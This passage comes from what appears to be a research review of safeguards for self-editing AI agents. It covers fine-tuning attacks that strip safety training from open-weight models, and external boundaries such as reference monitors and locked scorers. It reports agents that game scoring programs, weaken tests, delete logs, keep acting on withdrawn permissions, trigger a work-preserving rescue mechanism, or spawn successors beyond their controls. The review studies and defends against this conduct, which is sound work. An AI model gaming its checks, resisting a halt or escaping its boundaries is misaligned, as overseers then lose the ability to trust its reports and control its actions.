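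O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain. The questions and documents they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when a test question came with a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages at once. An agent that can search the web may therefore find the information that was filtered out of its training data.

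Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that one of the resulting models was not consistently harder to attack than an unfiltered one. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no rare information. A model also needs no rare information to skip a permission check, and no developer could filter out every text from which it might learn that a task goes faster without one.

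The results for knowledge are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suggest that success may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much data they removed.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the durability result. They rescaled some of the weights in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing either model's answers, then fine-tuned both models on questions about biological threats. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. A different rescaling of the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than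 the filtered one. At least part of the filtered model's apparent resistance therefore came from the numerical form of its weights rather than its lack of knowledge.

However, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% on new questions, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. This six-point gap is uncertain with only three runs of each model, but filtering may have had some effect. The runs were also much shorter than the longest ones in *Deep Ignorance*, so they do not directly retest its 10,000-step result.

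Rosati and colleagues also proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. One of their examples is a model with a single weight a. Its input X is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model's output is aX. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 changes a to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the model is then always right. It contained no information about the answer, but was one step away from learning it. Real models are far more complicated, and Rosati and colleagues still think filtering can be useful. Their proof rules out a guarantee based only on what a model knows at release.

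### Tests by other researchers

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defenses, including TAR, under nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, the researchers searched for the version of the attack that did the most damage, as a determined attacker would. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

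An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general ability. Without this limit, the results would include models that agree to help but no longer can. For example, the most harmful version of one model scored 18% on the ability test, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The released TAR model's worst case was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without TAR, but even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced average harmfulness in one and did not change it in the other two.

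These tests covered refusals but not filtered training data. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests on two models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

Zloczower and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to search at all or can just keep fine-tuning. They applied six defenses to each of four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. They kept the method and data fixed and measured harmfulness repeatedly during training, on the same 0-to-1 scale as Hossain and colleagues.

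All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases from 0.022 to 0.520. In the harshest runs on Llama-3.1, the defenses had almost no effect on final harmfulness. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The exception was VAA, a robust-alignment defense that concentrates on the safety examples a model currently handles worst. With VAA, the Zephyr model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but the model was less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on a test of general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. VAA did worse on the other models. On Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker would have ended up with a poor model.

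TAR was not among the six defenses, but Zloczower and colleagues describe earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary variations in an attack, such as a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions about TAR. The 72 runs used a single seed each and one set of harmful data, so the exact figures could change, but these limits are less likely to explain the consistent direction of the results.

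### The defender acts first

The developers of an open-weight model have to prepare it before release, while an attacker can examine the finished weights and then decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this puts the defender at a structural disadvantage. Developers who prepare a model by simulating attacks of 1,000 training steps may face an attacker who runs 5,000, and if they simulate 5,000, an attacker can still run more.

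The theory behind PATCHER shows the same problem. To prepare a model perfectly, its developers would need to know how each change to the weights affects the model after the real attack. They can only estimate this from the rehearsal. If the rehearsal lasts T<sub>train</sub> steps and the real attack lasts at least as long, T<sub>test</sub> steps, then for small training steps the relative error in the estimate is at most about

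aT<sub>test</sub> + b(T<sub>test</sub> − T<sub>train</sub>),

where a and b depend on the model and the step size. A longer rehearsal reduces the second term. The attacker chooses T<sub>test</sub>, however, and can make both terms grow by continuing to train.

A defense that only raises a model's initial error on harmful examples may delay an attacker very little. Suppose each step of fine-tuning reduces this error by 1%. If the defense makes the initial error 100 times larger, the attacker needs only about 458 extra steps to cancel the increase, because 0.99<sup>458</sup> is about 0.01. Making every step less effective would work better. If each step reduced the error by only 0.01%, the attack would take about 100 times as long.

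Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to slow training with SpecDef, a method that changes the weights so that the model gives the same answers but ordinary training has to take much smaller steps. They proved that this slows people who are not trying to get around it, but that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo SpecDef and a broad class of similar methods. The effort this takes grows only linearly with the size of the model.

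Tamper-resistant training determines where the weights start and how they first respond to change, but nothing brings them back once they have moved far enough. A spending check that runs outside the model does not have this weakness, because it tests every payment in the same way.

### When an agent trains its own weights

The 72 runs used only harmful examples, so their mean rise of 0.372 does not predict the effect on a self-editing agent that practices on coding problems. But such training can still weaken a safeguard unintentionally. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. Models that train on tasks they generate themselves have become less safe too.

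Suppose the laboratory's ordering agent has learned to refuse suspicious payments, and retrains every night on the day's completed orders. Refused orders never appear in that data, so every example shows the agent paying. After enough nights it may refuse less often, though no one has given it a harmful example or rewarded it for breaking a rule. If the agent trains by reinforcement learning and earns a reward for each completed order, the pressure is more direct, because every justified refusal forfeits a reward and training will tend to make refusals rarer. This is closer to a deliberate attack on the safeguard, even if neither the agent nor its owners are trying to remove it.

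The weights' resistance to change could also erode without an attacker. An agent that learns throughout its working life may eventually train for far longer than any rehearsal, so even slow erosion could add up.

The defender's disadvantage is much smaller, however, as long as the developers control the computers on which the agent trains. They can test the safeguard after each update, mix safety examples into the training data, or restore earlier weights. Developers lose these options when they release a model's weights openly, but with a self-editing agent they lose them only if it can train on, or copy itself to, computers they don't control.

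Tamper resistance may also be more useful against accidents than against attackers. Rosati and colleagues make this distinction, and recommend slowing down training to protect against accidental misuse even though a skilled attacker can defeat it. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this with a much weaker attack, in which only a small part of the data was harmful. After they tuned a look-ahead defense called Booster to resist this attack, harmfulness on one model was 0.07 instead of 0.56, but on another it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. The same defense failed against the full-strength attack. Neither team tested an agent that chose its own training.

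SpecDef slows learning of every kind, so such an agent would also improve more slowly at its work. If it looked for the reason, it might treat the protection as a fault and remove it, much as an agent might remove a spending check that keeps blocking orders. Resistant weights could also hinder developers, who might have to go back to an earlier copy of the model to correct a flawed safeguard they had trained in.

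For now, most self-editing agents are built around a frozen base model, whose weights they have no permission or means to train. Those weights may be no more tamper-resistant than any other model's. A model with ordinary safety training, stored in a file the agent cannot write to, is better protected against retraining than a model with TAR that the agent can fine-tune.

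## Does a fixed boundary around an agent do the same job?

Builders of self-editing agents now protect evaluators, permissions and logs much as they protect a frozen base model. They put these parts in separate programs that the agent cannot reach, and let it rewrite much of the rest. This can prevent tampering more reliably than a safeguard inside the agent. But an outside program can act only on what crosses the boundary, and its rules may be wrong.

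### The reference monitor

Security engineers faced a similar problem when people began to share large computers. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) advised the US Air Force on machines whose users would have different security clearances. The Air Force already had ways to keep outsiders off a computer, but a legitimate user who could write programs was harder to guard against, because that user might change the operating system to skip its own security controls. A self-editing agent could bypass its controls in much the same way.

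Anderson and a panel of experts concluded that designers have to build security into a system from the start. They also doubted that test attacks could show a system to be secure, because testers who fail to break in may have missed a flaw. At the time, every known team of testers had broken in.

The central idea from this work is the reference monitor, a check between programs and the resources they might use. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), the monitor must handle every relevant request, resist tampering, and be small and well specified enough for people to analyze. These requirements overlap with the conditions for the laboratory's spending check.

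| Spending check | Reference monitor |
|---|---|
| Unrewritable | Tamper-proof |
| Always consulted | Always invoked |
| Correctly informed | Not a separate requirement |
| Not a separate condition | Small enough to verify |

A locked check needs to be small enough to verify, because it is useful only if it does what its owners think it does. Anyone can verify the rule S + p ≤ 1,000 in a minute. If a language model with billions of weights reviews the payments instead, nobody can verify it that way, so it isn't a full reference monitor even if it is tamper-proof and always invoked.

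Getting correct information to a check is harder with agents than it was with the computers of 1972. An operating system can look up a user's clearance in its own table, but a check on an agent often relies on facts that the agent helps to produce. Agent 114 exploited this to defeat a function that it could neither see nor edit.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* also points out that a reference monitor enforces whatever policy its owners choose, including a mistaken one.

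A rule in an agent's prompt cannot be a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so that text can override the rule. The check must be outside the model, but that is not enough. The check must also cover every route to an action, and if it is itself a language model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

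*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* gives a small example of how enforcing a rule in code can work better than only writing it down. Its coding agents sometimes declared a repair finished without testing it. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, this happened in 15% of runs with the original harness. An optimizer then wrote a list of rules, the first of which forbade this, and the rate rose to 30%. Another version of the harness blocked the agent from finishing until a test had succeeded, and the rate was zero. That version had other improvements too, so the comparison is rough. When a stronger model used this version, one run in 20 still finished untested because the code made an exception for the agent's last turn.

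### Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent built around a boundary of this kind. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given calculation. Its editable part, the "genome", contains prompts, tools, skills and notes. The "kernel", which agents cannot write to, contains the scoring programs, the archive of earlier versions and the spending limits. This split lets the agent edit anything it might have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let it change its own grade.

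Each agent works in a fresh, closed-off environment, usually without network access. The environment contains no kernel code, passwords or hidden test data. Agents see a public score, but when a task has hidden data, a private score that only the kernel can access counts instead. The kernel also keeps its own record of tool calls rather than relying on the agent's report.

One agent proposes edits to the genome, and the kernel decides on each as follows:

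1. It rejects any edit that reaches outside the genome, changes a kernel file by even one byte, or involves more than 12 files.
2. It tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of which played no part in developing the edit. If the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, it rejects the edit.
3. It rejects any version that costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
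4. If the score rises by more than 0.3, it holds the edit until a person has reviewed it.

The last step is useful because a large gain may mean the agent has found a flaw in the test. A flaw that raised the score by only 0.2 would not trigger this step. The limits also apply to each edit separately, so small losses could add up. Ten accepted edits that each lost 0.03 would lower the score by 0.3, and five that each raised the agent's cost by half would multiply it by about 7.6.

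There is little evidence on how well this works, because the kernel has fully evaluated only one edit that the system derived itself. The edit added four pieces of advice, such as using the supplied checking program. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and kept a perfect score on the other, but the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. Ganesan saw no agent try to read hidden data or escape its environment, but did not search the logs systematically for attempts.

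Despite the boundary, agents exploited the scoring programs behind it four times, usually within a single round of attempts. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent appeared to reach a single parameter in two and a half minutes by rewriting four of the network's weights as constants in the code, which the scorer did not count. In another task, searching for planets in telescope data, one agent submitted 240 single dips in brightness after noticing that the scorer did not limit how many it could submit.

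These agents found answers that the kernel's scoring programs overrated, without having to touch the kernel. This is why Wei and colleagues warn that protecting the final assessment does not prevent this kind of gaming. Two of the scoring programs stayed exploitable for a full round, until Ganesan corrected them. In two of the four cases, the agents' reports had described the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those reports is an easy way to catch gaming, as long as the agents are candid.

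A locked scorer can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one mode, an agent chooses a research problem and writes the program that will score it. Other agents and the kernel then check that program before the kernel adopts it. One problem was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known method used 180. The agent set the scale the wrong way round:

score = (comparisons − 175) / (186 − 175).

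A method with 186 comparisons scored 1, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. None of the checks caught this mistake. It did no harm because no agent found a method with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated the discovery as a failure and left it out of its report. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on another task. The checks did catch an error in an earlier run, when an auditing agent found that the supposed record for a problem was out of date. This kept the system from announcing a false discovery.

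### Ouroboros

Ouroboros can change more of itself, including its core code and the code that manages its reviews. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy called Hope that had run for 161 days by August 2026. It talked with about 3,600 people through channels such as email, voice and social media. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. It recorded 1,085 changes to its own code and other files.

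The agent's files sit inside an outer program, the supervisor, which starts the agent and can stop it. If the operator sends "/panic", the supervisor ends every process before the agent can handle the message. A spending limit is also kept outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it.

A written constitution sets out what the agent should do. Its first five principles form a protected core that the agent cannot delete or demote. They let the agent rewrite its own code and prompts, but require it to submit changes for review and to accept shutdown, rollback and replacement by the operator.

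When the agent proposes a change, ordinary code takes a digital fingerprint of it. Several language models then review the change against the constitution. After the review, the code checks the fingerprint again and cancels the change if it was altered in the meantime. The code also does not record approval if too few reviewers have responded. Approval still depends on the models' judgment.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes, and any one of them can block a change. Together they would miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same changes.

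The owner also decides how strict the controls are, and a separate setting determines whether another model reviews the whole codebase. The strictest mode blocks all edits to the agent's files, a middle mode protects the files that govern the agent, and the most permissive mode allows edits even to protected files if the reviewers approve. The reviewers can therefore end up judging changes to the review process. The supervisor is a firmer limit because it does not depend on the reviewers.

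The table compares the main protections in the two systems.

| Protection | What enforces it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Infinity Machine* | | |
| Agents cannot reach kernel files or hidden scores | Code | No known attempts, but no systematic search |
| Limit on the cost of an edit | Code | Rejected the one edit it judged |
| Review of large gains | Code holds the edit and a person decides | No reported use |
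| Audit of scoring programs that agents write | Models, with code repeating their test attacks | Caught an outdated record, missed a reversed score |
| *Ouroboros* | | |
| Review of proposed changes | Models, with code checking fingerprints and numbers | Recently blocked 63.5% of attempts |
| Emergency stop and spending limit | Code | No recorded resistance to shutdown |

The 63.5% block rate suggests that the review is more than a formality, but it does not show how many of the blocked changes were dangerous or how many dangerous changes the reviewers approved. The absence of resistance to shutdown is also limited evidence, since it comes from one deployment's history and not from an experiment designed to provoke resistance.

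Deleting most of Hope's unsaved work once triggered a rescue mechanism in its code before an operator reset the system. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the operator's power to halt the agent separate from anything the agent develops to preserve its work.

### Old versions that outlast new rules

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* sums up its safety advice in one rule: a harness that can change must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. It cites audits in which self-improving agents frequently weakened tests or edited scoring scripts they had permission to change. Other agents could delete their own logs. By this standard, the most permissive mode of Ouroboros gives the agent too much influence over its own controls.

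The review recommends four boundaries:

- **Evaluator and logs.** They belong in read-only storage outside the agent's environment.
- **Permissions.** An edited version should never have wider access than its parent.
- **Memory and skills.** Developers should treat saved notes and generated tools as untrusted, record where they came from, and retest old versions when safety rules change.
- **Harness code.** Developers should test new parts automatically, including the code that handles errors.

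Read-only storage prevents tampering directly. Tracking the origins of memories and retesting old versions mostly help detect problems, so the review says developers should combine them with strict permissions.

Retesting matters because an archive can preserve a version that was safe only under earlier conditions. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that checked permissions, mostly to make them more efficient. One shortcut stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when a version number changed. Programs with this shortcut passed every test. The researchers then introduced a new way to withdraw permission that did not change the version number, and these programs kept acting on permission that had been withdrawn.

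The researchers followed 48 histories of such edits. When the system relied on old scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of them, although the archive always contained a correct alternative. When it rescored the archive under the new rules, it kept no programs that were unsafe on the same tests. A separate set of tests still found three, so rescoring can miss problems that its tests don't cover.

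Which program the system retests also matters. In a related experiment with 72 histories, checking only the version that further edits would start from left 22 unsafe programs running. When the system checked the version that would run, no running program was unsafe on the original tests.

A boundary that rejects bad edits can still leave a bad program in place. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. Each time, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while returning to the original made it safe. The original worked because the rules had not changed in this experiment. If the rules have changed, the original must pass the current tests too, and if no available version passes, the system should pause. Self-editing still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests, under stricter policies that required full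 testing or returned to a tested earlier version.

### Improvement without self-editing

Developers could avoid some of these problems by not letting a working agent edit itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI can improve rapidly without agents that rewrite themselves. Research and development consists of many separate tasks. AI systems can automate more and more of them, and the resulting tools can help build better ones. The improvement happens across a distributed system of services, and agents are among its products. Drexler therefore expected strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful even as they became easier to build.

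On this model, the laboratory's ordering agent would send reports of failed orders to a separate development service. The service would propose a new version, test it and install it if it passed. The ordering agent, whose task is to get orders through, could not change the spending check. Drexler also thought that people could guide and monitor development from outside the central research process without slowing it down.

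Infinity Machine's results offer some support for this view. All its discoveries came from the original genome, and Ganesan judged that hand-made changes were decisive for several. For example, after Ganesan replaced the agents' mathematics strategies, the next session improved on a published result in quantum computing. This shows that outside development can work, but a single rejected edit is too little evidence to conclude that self-editing cannot. Ouroboros's benchmark results do not settle the question either, because its developers turned off changes to its core during the tests.

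If an outside service develops the agent, that service has to be trusted instead. If the service consists of AI agents, someone has to protect the tests it uses and limit what it can install. Drexler wrote that such a system would mitigate the problem of controlling advanced agents but not solve it, and that the same services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Inside and outside compared

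A boundary and an internal safeguard have different information and fail in different ways. A spending check that runs on the bank's computer is a boundary, while a model's trained tendency to refuse suspicious payments is an internal safeguard.

| | Safeguard inside the model | Boundary around the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information it can use | The request, its context and the model's reasoning | Actions that cross the boundary, and records from other sources |
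| How it can fail | Retraining, a misleading context or a change of base model | An unguarded route, false inputs or a harmful action that the rule allows |
| Who can repair it | Developers with access to the weights, usually by retraining | Whoever controls the outside program, often with a small edit |
| When the agent builds a successor | The successor may not inherit it | It works only if the successor's actions also cross it |

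If the model detected something odd in a supplier's emails, it could refuse a payment that the bank's check would allow. But a persuasive email might lead the model to approve the payment anyway, and would have no effect on the bank's check.

A self-editing agent might also lose the refusal without changing any weights. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent that can choose its base model could switch to one that refuses different requests through an ordinary settings change. The bank's check would work the same way with either model.

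An outside evaluator can provide evidence unaffected by the agent's beliefs and wishes, which is what Fodor most valued in closed perception. A private score does this if the agent cannot reach the data behind it. The planet-hunting agents could not change the score for a given answer, but they could still choose answers that the scorer overrated.

A boundary outside the agent is easier to repair than the agent itself. Changing a spending limit takes one line of code and should not affect how the agent writes emails, whereas retraining a model may change other behavior as well. But repairing the boundary does not undo actions it has already failed to stop. Wei and colleagues note that restoring a robot's earlier software cannot reverse an injury.

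### When an agent builds a successor

A boundary can fail even if every version of an agent obeys it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend up to 100 units of money. It makes two improved copies of itself, and each passes review and inherits the same limit, so together the copies can spend 200. Two copies can also leak data that neither could leak alone if one can read private files and the other can send messages outside the company.

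Zhu and Wang's solution is a shared record, outside all the agents, of what each one may do. It treats permission as something that copies have to divide between them. Suppose the laboratory's agent has spent $800 of its $1,000 when it splits into two copies. Their limits for the rest of the day can add up to no more than $200:

L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1,000 − 800 = 200.

When a new version replaces the old one, the record retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash cannot leave both active. If the owners restore that morning's version, they recover its code but not the $800 already spent. Withdrawing a permission from an agent also withdraws it from every descendant that depends on it.

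Zhu and Wang proved that these rules hold if the record is complete and secure and every relevant action has to pass through it. They tested 32 decisions in two implementations, and all 64 results were as expected. Another test covered an edit made by the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't rule out that a capable agent could find a way around them.

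The requirement that every action pass through the record is the hardest to guarantee. An agent might start a successor on a rented computer, with its own bank account, and the successor's actions would never reach the laboratory's check. Omohundro expected agents to get around barriers in this way. An exact copy of the model would at least keep a tendency stored in the weights, though a successor built on a different model would not inherit it. For the outside boundary to work, its owners would have to limit the agent's access to computers, accounts and networks before it could build a successor outside the boundary.
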